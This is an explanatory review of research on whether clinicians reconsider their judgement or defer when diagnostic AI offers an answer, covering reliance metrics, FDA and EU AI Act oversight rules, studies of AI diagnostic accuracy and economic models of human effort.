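# Do clinicians reconsider or defer when a machine offers a judgement? Theory, experiments and field evidence

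## Reconsidering, deferring and ignoring: the question explained

Many clinicians now see a computer's judgement of a patient before they settle on their own. A reasoning aid is any system that shows a clinician a diagnosis, probability, recommendation or critique for a particular case but leaves the decision to the clinician. Researchers in medicine, psychology and economics study whether the aid's output leads the clinician to reconsider the case, replaces the clinician's own thinking, or makes no difference.

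Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough, a mild fever and chest pain that sharpens when she breathes in. The doctor sees a faint shadow on her X-ray and thinks of pneumonia. The hospital's software, using her symptoms, vital signs and blood results, produces a list of possible diagnoses with pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at the top.

The doctor might go back to the patient, ask about recent journeys, feel her calves, find nothing that suggests a clot, and stay with pneumonia. The same checks might instead reveal a swollen left leg and a long flight she had not thought to mention, and the doctor would change the diagnosis. A busier doctor might read the top line of the software's list and start treatment for a clot. Another, who has seen the software propose embolism for half the week's chest pain cases, might carry on with the antibiotics.

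Clinicians reconsider when they go back to the patient, or to their own reasons, because of the aid's output, whether or not they change their answer. They defer when they adopt the aid's answer without examining the case again, and they ignore the aid when they carry on as before.

| What the doctor does | Examines the case again? | Diagnosis in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Looks again and keeps the answer | Yes | Pneumonia |
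| Looks again and changes it | Yes | Embolism |
| Adopts the suggestion unexamined | No | Embolism |
| Ignores the suggestion | No | Pneumonia |

Someone who later reads only the record will find two diagnoses and cannot tell how each of the four doctors reached theirs. If the software had also put pneumonia first, all four would have written the same diagnosis. If the list was on the screen before a doctor had formed a view, the reader also cannot tell whether that doctor changed their mind. Researchers can solve this last problem by asking doctors to write down a diagnosis before they see the software's answer, but a changed diagnosis still does not show whether the doctor re-examined the case first. To find that out, researchers need other evidence, such as time spent, questions asked or eye movements.

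The patient's outcome also doesn't show whether a doctor reconsidered or deferred. If the woman does have a clot, the doctor who deferred and the doctor who found the swollen leg were both right. Their judgements could differ on a later patient for whom the software is wrong, because only the second doctor has a habit that could reveal the mistake. The swollen leg is an example of contextual information, which means facts about the patient that the clinician has, or can get, and the machine does not have.

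Real behaviour is less tidy than the table. A doctor may glance back at the X-ray for two seconds, or order a lung scan because the software listed embolism and the scan will confirm it or rule it out. Ordering the scan counts as reconsidering because the doctor is examining the case again, though the doctor may have done very little thinking.

### The kinds of aid

Reasoning aids differ in what they show on the screen, and this affects how easily a clinician can reconsider a case. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's explanation of which programs it regulates as medical devices, includes examples of most kinds of aid.

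Image-reading software marks the regions of an X-ray, mammogram or tissue slide where it detects something abnormal. A mark shows the clinician where to look, so checking it can take seconds, but continuing to search the rest of the image with the same care is harder.

A risk score reduces a patient's record to one number. One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Unless the software also shows which inputs raised the number, the clinician has nothing in particular to re-examine.

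Other programs list possible diagnoses, as in the case of the woman with chest pain. A doctor can partly agree with a list. For example, a doctor whose own diagnosis is third can take that as support or as a warning.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can set out in prose the findings for and against a diagnosis, name the test that would decide it, and respond to a clinician's questions. Clinicians can check the stated reasons, but fluent reasons can also persuade them when the conclusion is wrong. Some researchers want to use this persuasive power deliberately, by having the machine produce strong arguments against the expert's view.

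Background checkers run unseen until something triggers an alert. They may warn a doctor who is about to give a non-selective beta blocker to a patient with asthma, or flag low potassium when someone prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. A prescriber who relies on these alerts may assume that a prescription is safe when none appears.

### Too much weight, too little, and the right amount

"Reconsidering" and "deferring" describe what a clinician does, while other terms describe whether the clinician gives the machine's output too much weight, too little or the right amount.

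Automation bias means giving the output more weight than its accuracy warrants. It is easiest to see when a clinician follows a wrong output. The FDA divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of commission, the clinician follows incorrect advice, for example by treating the woman for a clot she does not have. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no prompt came, for example by missing a dangerous drug combination that the checker did not flag.

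Automation neglect is the reverse error, giving the output less weight than its accuracy warrants. The doctor who dismisses every suggestion of embolism makes this error if the software is right more often than the doctor is.

Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the aid is wrong. Researchers can apply this standard only afterwards, once they have the true diagnosis. Clinicians at the bedside do not yet know which outputs are wrong, so they can approach the standard only if they have some way of telling good outputs from bad.

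These terms do not correspond neatly to what the clinician does. Suppose an aid is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a clinician working alone is right in 70. If the clinician always defers, five patients get a wrong diagnosis, but deferring is still the best policy if the clinician cannot tell which five cases the aid got wrong. Following a single wrong output is therefore weak evidence of automation bias, which depends on whether the clinician ignored grounds for doubt.

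A second look can also be biased. A doctor who has just read "embolism" may feel the calf again and find it a little swollen, when an hour earlier it seemed normal. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of a related effect, confirmation bias, in which clinicians may scrutinise an output less thoroughly when it fits what they already suspect. If they stop checking because the output matches their suspicion, they can miss a mistake that they and the machine have both made.

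### Rules that count on the clinician

The distinction matters in practice because those who regulate and deploy these systems often treat the clinician as the safeguard. AHRQ describes the clinician's role as shifting from decision-maker to reviewer of AI output, a "final filter" who accepts, rejects or revises what the software produces. This arrangement assumes that human reviewers are effective and consistent, which the agency says is not always true. One reason it gives is automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system poorly, especially a highly reliable one. When errors are rare, people become less vigilant and miss the few that occur.

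In the United States, whether clinicians can review software's recommendations for themselves helps determine whether the government regulates it. Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. First, it must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. Second, it must work with medical information about a patient or with general medical knowledge. Third, it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional examine the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation when making decisions about a patient.

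The FDA issued its current guidance on these criteria, which is not legally binding, on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month. For software to meet the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, identify the inputs the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm and on what data. It also recommends that the output show the clinician any missing or unexpected data for the patient.

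Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the criterion because, in FDA's view, a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. FDA also holds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. It does not intend to enforce device rules on the cardiovascular risk program if the program otherwise meets the criteria, but it would treat the program as a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. Image-reading software remains a device regardless of any explanation that comes with it.

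All of this concerns whether a clinician could review the recommendation. FDA notes that developers may in some cases need usability testing to see if their design meets the criterion, but the criterion does not depend on how often clinicians review recommendations in daily practice. Reviewing the basis of a recommendation also differs from reconsidering the case, since a doctor can read how a developer validated an algorithm without examining the patient's leg again.

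The European Union's AI Act names automation bias explicitly. The Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, places the strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provision on human oversight as it stands after the amendments of July 2026. Providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. They must also supply them in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to stay aware that people may rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

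The European wording groups automatic reliance with over-reliance, but the two are worth distinguishing. Relying automatically is deferring, which can be harmless or even wise when the system is accurate, while over-relying is automation bias proper. The law's remedy for both is to make the provider responsible for fostering awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. For example, if a hospital halves the time its radiologists have for each scan, this can increase deferring by more than any warning from the manufacturer can reduce it.

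Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The later date applies to AI-enabled medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), which was written when the deal was still provisional. The duties may also change before then. The new law directs the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it may limit certain requirements, including human oversight, because existing product law already gives equal or better protection.

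### How good the machines are

These rules treat the clinician as a check on the machine. This is easiest to defend when the clinician is the better diagnostician, but in several recent tests the machine was much better.

In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The company had introduced the system in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), along with an evaluation that resembles a consultation. The system starts with the patient's initial complaint and must ask questions and order tests, step by step, before it gives a diagnosis. Several AI agents, each built on a language model, divide the work of questioning, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis.

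The *Science* study used two sets of simulated cases (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*). On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83.2% of the time, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 more typical cases, drawn from the records of emergency patients whom a hospital later admitted, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests MAI-DxO ordered cost an estimated third to half as much as those the physicians chose.

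Most of this ability comes from the underlying language models. According to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short, basic prompt, and the orchestration added about four percentage points. So a hospital does not need a specialised product to have an aid that outscores its generalists on such cases.

The physicians in the study worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle the harder cases. No one examined a living patient, so the physicians lacked much of the contextual information available at the bedside. Another *Science* study, from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, came closer to practice by including actual cases from Beth Israel's emergency department. The researchers graded diagnoses at three points between triage and hospital admission. Michigan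 Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed the doctors.

Deferring to machines of this quality can raise accuracy. A physician who adopted MAI-DxO's answer in all 325 emergency cases would be right in about 261, compared with about 152 at the physicians' own rate. But the other 64 or so answers would be wrong, and all of them would go into the record because nobody would be in a position to stop them.

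The two accuracy rates alone don't show how many of the machine's 64 errors a physician could have caught, because that depends on whether physicians and the machine misdiagnose the same patients. If their errors were unrelated, the physician alone would have been right in about 30 of the 64, and correcting exactly those 30 would raise accuracy from 80% to about 90%. But there would also be about 139 cases in which the machine was right and the physician wrong, so when only one of the two was right, it would be the machine more than four times out of five. A physician who settled every disagreement in favour of their first impression would therefore lose far more correct diagnoses than they gained.

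Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to overrule such a machine. A good reason has to come from the particular case, such as the swollen leg or a blood result entered under the wrong name, and a clinician who does not look again will seldom find it. Deferring also deprives the hospital of independent judgements, which are one of the few early signs that the software has become less accurate after an update or is being used on patients unlike those in its training data.

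## How reconsidering and deferring are measured

Some researchers ask for a diagnosis both before and after the clinician sees the machine's output. Psychologists call this design the judge-advisor system, with the clinician as judge and the machine as advisor. By comparing both answers with the true diagnosis, researchers can see whether the clinician changed the diagnosis and whether the change improved it.

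### Counting switches

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a scan shows a clot. If the clinician and the machine disagree, exactly one of them is right, and there are four possible results.

| First answer | Machine's answer | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong to right |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Kept wrong |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept right |
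| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right to wrong |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two rates on these results:

relative AI reliance = wrong to right / (wrong to right + kept wrong)

relative self-reliance = kept right / (kept right + right to wrong)

Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that people adopt when their own first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is the share of their own correct answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. A clinician who could always tell whether the advice or their own answer was right would score 1 on both.

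Both rates leave out cases in which the clinician's first answer matched the machine's. If the final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether the clinician relied on the machine or on their own judgement.

The two rates need to be read together, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows. They asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants who saw the machine's answer without an explanation adopted 29.6% of its correct advice and kept 71.9% of their own correct answers when the machine was wrong. They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they adopted correct advice. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who switched at random in three out of ten disagreements would produce nearly the same numbers. When the machine also highlighted the words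 behind its answer, participants accepted 38.9% of the correct advice and 30.6% of the wrong advice, so they were slightly better at telling the two apart.

A combined score can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. The gain came from participants following correct advice more often.

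### One hundred cases

Accuracy alone can leave out a lot, as a worked example shows. In a set of 100 yes-or-no cases, the clinician's first answer and the machine's are both right in 60 and both wrong in 10. Only the clinician is right in another 10, and only the machine is right in the remaining 20. Four clinicians with the same first answers could behave as follows.

| Clinician | Good corrections adopted (of 20) | Own correct answers kept (of 10) | Final answers correct | Final answers that match the machine's |
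|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the machine | 0 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Always defers | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| Chooses, with mistakes | 14 | 6 | 80 | 88 |
| Always picks the right side | 20 | 10 | 90 | 90 |

The clinician who sometimes chooses wrongly gets 80 cases right: 60 where both they and the machine were correct, 14 where they accepted the machine's correction, and 6 where they rightly kept their own answer. The clinician who always defers also gets 80. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would rate the two equally, though the first has a relative self-reliance of 60% and the second has zero.

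The difference would show if the machine got worse. Suppose a software update makes it wrong in 10 of the 60 cases that both used to get right. The deferring clinician would drop to 70. If the one who chooses resisted the new errors as often as the old ones, they would still get about 6 of those 10 cases right and drop only to 76.

The last column shows why agreement with a good machine is not evidence of deference. A clinician who never looks at the output still agrees with the machine in 70 cases, because both are right in 60 and make the same mistake in 10. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore separates the agreement fraction from the switch fraction. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the machine's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the machine's answer. The clinician who chooses with mistakes has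 an agreement fraction of 88% and a switch fraction of 60% (18 out of 30).

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed a study in which 12 radiologists in Italy read 120 knee scans, first alone and then with a simulated aid that was right 80% of the time. Alone, the radiologists were right 79% of the time. Their final answers matched the aid's in 71% of cases, but they changed an answer to match it in only about 3%. Most of the agreement could occur without any reliance on the aid, because two readers with those accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree about 67% of the time.

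### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

A clinician can lose accuracy by switching to the machine's answer too often or too rarely, or by switching at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, proposed a way to separate these losses. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the machine's answer when it differs from the person's own. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

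Always deferring is the better of the two simple policies and gives 80 correct answers in the 100 cases. A decision-maker who could recognise every error would get 90, so collaboration can add at most 10 correct answers. That decision-maker would side with the machine in 20 of the 30 disagreements.

The clinician who chooses with mistakes sides with the machine in 18 cases. If all 18 switches had been correct, this clinician would have scored 60 + 18 + 10 = 88. The clinician therefore lost 2 correct answers by switching slightly too rarely and the other 8 by switching in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these the reliance loss and the discrimination loss, and express them as fractions of the possible gain, here 0.2 and 0.8. The clinician who always defers has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss, because someone who accepts everything never chooses between cases.

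Of these two clinicians, one needs better information about when the machine tends to fail, and the other needs to stop accepting every answer. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions, they found that participants did rely on the machine too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the machine's answers to accept.

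In another reanalysed experiment, the machine was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from using their judgements as well as the machine's. Such an experiment cannot show whether people collaborate well with a machine, because even good collaboration would add almost nothing.

The method's weak point is the figure of 90, which assumes that something in each case shows whether the machine or the clinician is right. If the machine's errors look just like its successes, nobody can do better than 80, and a clinician loses nothing by always deferring. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the ideal score. Their main results use the upper estimate, which overstates what a person could have achieved because it treats every outcome as knowable in advance. They report that the lower estimate supports the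 same conclusions.

### Technology dominance

In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) call the machine's influence on the person technology dominance. They divide it into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, algorithm appreciation. In the table of switches, automation bias corresponds to moves from right to wrong, and algorithm appreciation to moves from wrong to right.

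Campagner and colleagues turned this idea into several measures. Dominance strength is the number of changed answers divided by the number of outputs shown. Dominance orientation is the number of changes for the better minus the number for the worse, divided by all changes, so it runs from −1 to +1. In the 100 cases, the clinician who always defers has a strength of 0.30 and an orientation of 0.33. The one who chooses with mistakes has a strength of 0.18 and an orientation of 0.56, because this clinician changed fewer answers but a larger share of the changes were for the better.

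They measure automation bias as an odds ratio, which compares the odds that wrong advice misleads the clinician with the odds that the clinician resists it:

automation bias = [right to wrong / (N − right to wrong)] / [kept right / (N − kept right)]

N is the total number of cases. The ratio is (4/96) / (6/94), or about 0.65, for the clinician who chooses with mistakes. A value well above 1 means that wrong advice misleads the clinician more often than not. The ratio is infinite for the clinician who always defers, because that clinician never keeps a correct answer when the advice is wrong. Even an infinite ratio does not prove bias, because the ratio measures only outcomes, not the clinician's grounds for doubt.

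Campagner and colleagues also try to measure the machine's influence when it and the clinician initially agree, by asking clinicians how confident they are before and after they see the output. They count a rise in confidence as appropriate when both are right, and a fall as appropriate when both are wrong. This detects influence that doesn't change the clinician's answer, but a clinician can become more confident without looking at the case again.

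### Weight of advice

Many aids give a probability instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers measure how far the clinician moves towards the machine's estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a general practitioner (GP) puts a patient's risk of bowel cancer at 10%, sees 30% from a risk calculator and settles on 20%. The GP has moved halfway towards the calculator's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the GP didn't move, and 1 means the GP fully adopted the calculator's estimate.

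Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave British GPs written cases and estimates from a real cancer calculator. On average, the GPs weighted the calculator and their own judgement about equally. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, asked 283 palliative care clinicians how likely patients with advanced cancer were to survive two weeks. All of them received the same algorithmic estimates, but half believed these came from another clinician. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.44, while the others gave it 0.31.

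The formula fails when the first estimate equals the advice, because it divides by zero. Researchers usually drop these cases, which removes few numerical estimates (2.33% of answers in *Belief Revision and Delusions* and 0.67% in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*). If the answers were yes or no, dropping them would remove every case of initial agreement, which is 70 of the 100 cases in the example.

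The weight can also be misleading when the advice is close to the clinician's first estimate. A GP who starts at 29%, sees 30% and ends at 31% has moved by only two percentage points but has a weight of 2. Bruun and colleagues reduced all values above 1 to 1, while *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* excluded only values above 2 or below −1. Two studies could therefore report different averages for the same behaviour. Some researchers also ignore the direction of each difference. A GP who drops from 10% to 0% after seeing 30% then gets a weight of 0.5, as if they had moved towards the advice, unless the researchers remove the case.

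The average weight people give to advice can fail to describe any individual. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, model advice-taking as a mixture in which people sometimes keep their own estimate, sometimes adopt the advice entirely and sometimes settle in between. A mean weight of 0.4 could come from clinicians who all move 40% of the way towards the advice, or from a group in which four in ten adopt it and the rest do not move.

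The formula does not include the true answer, so a weight of 0.9 may be sensible with one machine and dangerous with another. A weight of 0 could come from a clinician who checked the case carefully and kept their original judgement, or from one who ignored the output.

### Signs of attention

To tell those two clinicians apart, researchers record what people do between seeing the output and answering. They most often record fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), reading time, mouse movements, use of the patient's file and the text of the case notes. Each of these can have causes other than renewed thought about the patient.

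| Record | What it may indicate | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixations on part of an image | The clinician inspected that part | The eye rests on a finding that the clinician does not recognise |
| Longer reading time | More careful thought | An interruption, tiredness or a confusing screen |
| Clicks and hovering | Interest in an explanation or finding | A click that the software requires, or a pointer left where it was |
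| Opening the clinical history | A search for contextual information | Routine, or a search for facts that support the machine's answer |
| More words in the case notes | More reasons considered | Templates, copied text or fear of a lawsuit |

The absence of a trace is just as ambiguous. A doctor who took the history in person does not need to open it again, and an experienced radiologist can notice an abnormality in peripheral vision without ever fixating on it.

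Response time is especially hard to interpret because people can answer quickly whether they accept or reject advice. In *How Expert Advice Influences Decision Making*, volunteers estimated apartment prices before and after receiving advice. They responded faster when the advice came from an expert, and gave that advice more weight. They also responded faster when the advice was far from their first estimate, but gave it less weight.

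Comparisons of viewing time are more useful than raw totals. If a radiologist normally spends 20 seconds on a region but spends 40 when the aid contradicts the first reading, the extra time is probably related to the disagreement. Where the radiologist looked also matters, because the extra time may have been spent on the machine's explanation rather than the scan.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, which is to infer from people's decisions which information they use. This assumes that any fact a clinician uses will eventually affect some answers.

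### What each design can show

Researchers can count how often clinicians change their answers only in a clinician-first design, where the clinician records an answer before seeing the machine's output. In many hospitals, the output is on the screen from the start. A machine-first study is closer to that practice, but it has no initial answer to compare with the final one.

When clinicians see the machine's output before judging a case, nobody knows what each of them would have answered alone. A machine-first study therefore needs a control arm, a group that judges the same cases without aid. Suppose the control group is right in 70% of the cases on which the machine errs, and the machine-first group in 50%. The wrong outputs then lowered accuracy on those cases by 20 percentage points. This figure is a group average, so it does not identify the clinicians whom the machine misled.

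The control group must also work entirely without the aid. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested 259 clinicians on hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each diagnosed three patients without AI and then six with it. For some clinicians, the software hid its least reliable predictions and displayed a message that it was deferring to them. Their accuracy on those diagnoses was 64%, close to the 66% that clinicians achieved without AI. But they missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than clinicians without AI, possibly because they took the absence of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Practice or tiredness may also have affected the comparison, because the cases without AI always came first.

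Some imaging studies have each clinician read the same cases twice, once with the aid and once without, separated by a wash-out period meant to let the clinician forget the images. Clinicians serve as their own controls, and they do not record an unaided answer just before seeing the aid's. However, people are inconsistent even without a machine. If a radiologist changes one answer in ten between two unaided readings, attributing every difference to the aid will overstate its influence. A second unaided reading would show how large this error is.

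A further problem is that accurate machines give researchers few chances to see whether clinicians resist a mistake. If an aid is wrong in 5 cases out of 100 and the clinician is right in half of those, relative self-reliance is calculated from only two or three answers. To get more such cases, researchers can deliberately insert wrong outputs or select cases on which a real system failed, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

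Both methods raise the error rate, which changes how much reliance is sensible. The software that Schemmer and colleagues used was 86% accurate, but they chose the hotel reviews so that it was right on half of them. Half of the reviews were fake, so the advice was no better than a coin toss. The participants did not know that, but their reluctance to follow the advice is still poor evidence that people undervalue good machines. Planted errors can also be too easy to spot if they fall on simple cases that a real system would get right.

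Planting errors would be unethical when real decisions are at stake. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided doing so in a study of admissions to a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models whose score bands differed for more than 70% of applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. If officers admitted more applicants when shown the higher of the two scores, the score must have influenced them. Across 19,545 applications, the researchers found little sign of such influence.

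The same design would work with two equally good clinical risk scores, and researchers would not need to know the right answer for any patient. The design would not show whether clinicians had considered the score and rejected it or had never looked at it.

### How a first answer changes the second

Asking clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the software's output gives researchers their clearest measure of switching, but it may also change the behaviour they want to measure. The clinician has to examine the case first, so a doctor who would normally glance at the software's list and accept the top suggestion now has their own view to compare with it.

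The first answer can also act as an anchor. Pálfi and colleagues describe the theory that people stay too close to their initial estimate and so think less about the advice. People also seem to favour an estimate because they believe it is their own. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, researchers secretly swapped some participants' first estimates with the advice, so that people saw their own number labelled as someone else's. According to *Context of advice*, these participants discounted their original estimates in favour of the numbers they believed were theirs.

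Other effects may work in the opposite direction. Clinicians who are asked for a second answer may think the researchers expect a change, and they may correct slips on a second look that they would have caught without the machine. Researchers can estimate both effects by having a control group answer twice without advice.

Anchoring and ownership both make clinicians hold on to their own answers, so clinician-first experiments may understate how often clinicians defer when they see the output first. If clinicians in these experiments seldom give up a correct answer, that should not much reassure a hospital whose software shows its diagnosis at the start.

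## Theories of when a prediction raises or lowers human effort

Looking at a case again takes a clinician time and attention, and it helps only if there is a mistake to find. Economists have built models of effort on this trade-off. A machine's output changes how likely a mistake is, so it can make a second look more or less worthwhile.

### When a second look pays

In the 100 yes-or-no cases of the previous section, the clinician and the machine agreed on 70 and disagreed on 30. Suppose an uncorrected error costs 10 units, and a second look costs c units and halves the chance of error. The clinician knows how often each of them is right but cannot tell which cases are the difficult ones. A second look is worth its cost if

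10 × chance of error × ½ > c

Without the machine, the clinician is wrong in 30 of 100 cases, and looking again saves an average of 1.5 units per case. When the machine agrees, both are wrong in only 10 of 70 cases, so the average saving drops to 0.71 units. When the machine disagrees, the clinician is wrong in 20 of the 30 cases and the machine in 10, so the machine's answer is the better fallback. Looking again then saves an average of 1.67 units compared with adopting the machine's answer unexamined.

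| Situation | Chance of error without a second look | Saving from a second look | If c = 1 | If c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 30% | 1.50 | Looks again | Keeps first answer |
| Machine agrees | 14% (10/70) | 0.71 | Keeps first answer | Keeps first answer |
| Machine disagrees | 33% (10/30) | 1.67 | Looks again | Adopts machine's answer |

Clinicians therefore scrutinise a case less when the machine agrees with them. When it disagrees, they reconsider if a second look takes little effort and defer if it takes a lot. Whether the machine raises or lowers total effort also depends on c, the effort a second look takes. At c = 1, the machine reduces the number of second looks from 100 to 30. At c = 1.6, a clinician working alone would never look again, but one with the machine would look again in the 30 cases where it disagrees.

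A machine can reduce a clinician's effort without increasing errors. At c = 1, the clinician working alone looks at everything twice and makes 15 errors. With the machine, the clinician misses the 10 shared errors and makes 5 more in the disagreements, for the same total of 15. The clinician saves 70 second looks, and the patients are no better or worse off.

A better machine can also leave the accuracy of final decisions unchanged. If it were right in 25 of the 30 disagreements instead of 20, a second look would save only 0.83 units, and at c = 1 the clinician would defer. There would still be 15 errors, 10 shared and 5 from the machine alone, because the clinician's reduced effort would exactly offset the machine's improvement.

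The weakest assumption is that a second look always halves the chance of error. When a scan misleads both the clinician and the machine, looking at it again may reveal little. A second look can be more useful when the two disagree, especially if the machine marks the spot that the clinician overlooked.

### Better machines and less effort

Some economists expect good machines to replace human effort. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model an employer who can give a decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choices fit the employer's aims better than the person's, but the employer also wants the person to put effort into learning about the options. An employer who needs that effort may do best to leave the decision with the person and invest less in making the AI reliable.

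In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter deciding whether a job candidate is good. A machine scores the candidate, and the more precise the machine, the more strongly its score separates good candidates from bad ones. The recruiter can decide from the score alone or investigate, which reveals the truth but takes effort that lowers the payoff by C, a value between 0 and ½. A correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter therefore investigates only when the score leaves the probability that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C.

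A more precise machine gives more scores outside this range, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates. The figures below are the model's results for a pool in which half the candidates are good and C is 0.2.

| Machine's accuracy alone | Candidates the recruiter investigates | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 88% | 26% | 96.3% |
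| 97% | 6% | 98.8% |

As the machine improves, accuracy first falls and then rises. It is lowest when the machine is good enough to trust but still makes mistakes. The recruiter behaves sensibly throughout, because they value the effort saved more than the accuracy lost. The employer bears the loss, as a patient would in a hospital.

The left side of the U depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. This assumption also implies that people who underrate the machine never make worse decisions, since their extra effort always leads to the right answer. Dell'Acqua notes that the curve would be J-shaped if effort only improved the odds of finding the truth. The assumption does not fit the Microsoft study, where the machine was far more accurate than physicians working alone.

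### The recruiter experiment

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each screen 44 applications for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications described real people whose mathematics scores were known from an international test of adult skills. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

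Recruiters without AI spent 20 seconds on an application. Those with the 75% tool spent about 30 seconds, and those with the 85% tool spent about 20. All groups opened about the same number of sections per application. So the weaker tool made recruiters slower, but there is no clear sign that the better tool made them less attentive than they were without AI. One explanation, based on the second-look rule, is that a weaker machine disagrees with people more often and gives them a less reliable answer to fall back on.

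The accuracy results are less clear than the paper's title suggests. Recruiters chose correctly 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the better tool and 75.4% with the weaker one. The gap between the two tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point measure that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

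Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the 85% tool would have gained about ten percentage points by always following it, which suggests they deferred too little. Even recruiters whose tool was always right, and who knew it was right more than 99% of the time, overruled it in about 15% of cases. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", so this wording, as well as the stated accuracy, may have affected how recruiters behaved.

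The more experienced recruiters gained most from the weaker tool but did worse than novices when both used the perfect one, because they were more inclined to trust their own judgement.

### When attention is scarce

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, reach different conclusions using rational inattention, a theory in which people choose how closely to examine something, and removing more uncertainty takes more mental effort. In their model, the machine provides accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which takes no mental effort to read. The person then decides how much further to look.

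Let μ be the probability of disease before the clinician looks, and λ the cost of attention relative to the value of a correct decision. Time pressure raises λ and higher stakes lower it. The Boyacı and colleagues formula for the person's choices implies that the clinician examines the case only if

1 / (1 + e^(1/λ)) < μ < 1 / (1 + e^(−1/λ))

Outside this range, the clinician is already so sure that looking is not worth the trouble.

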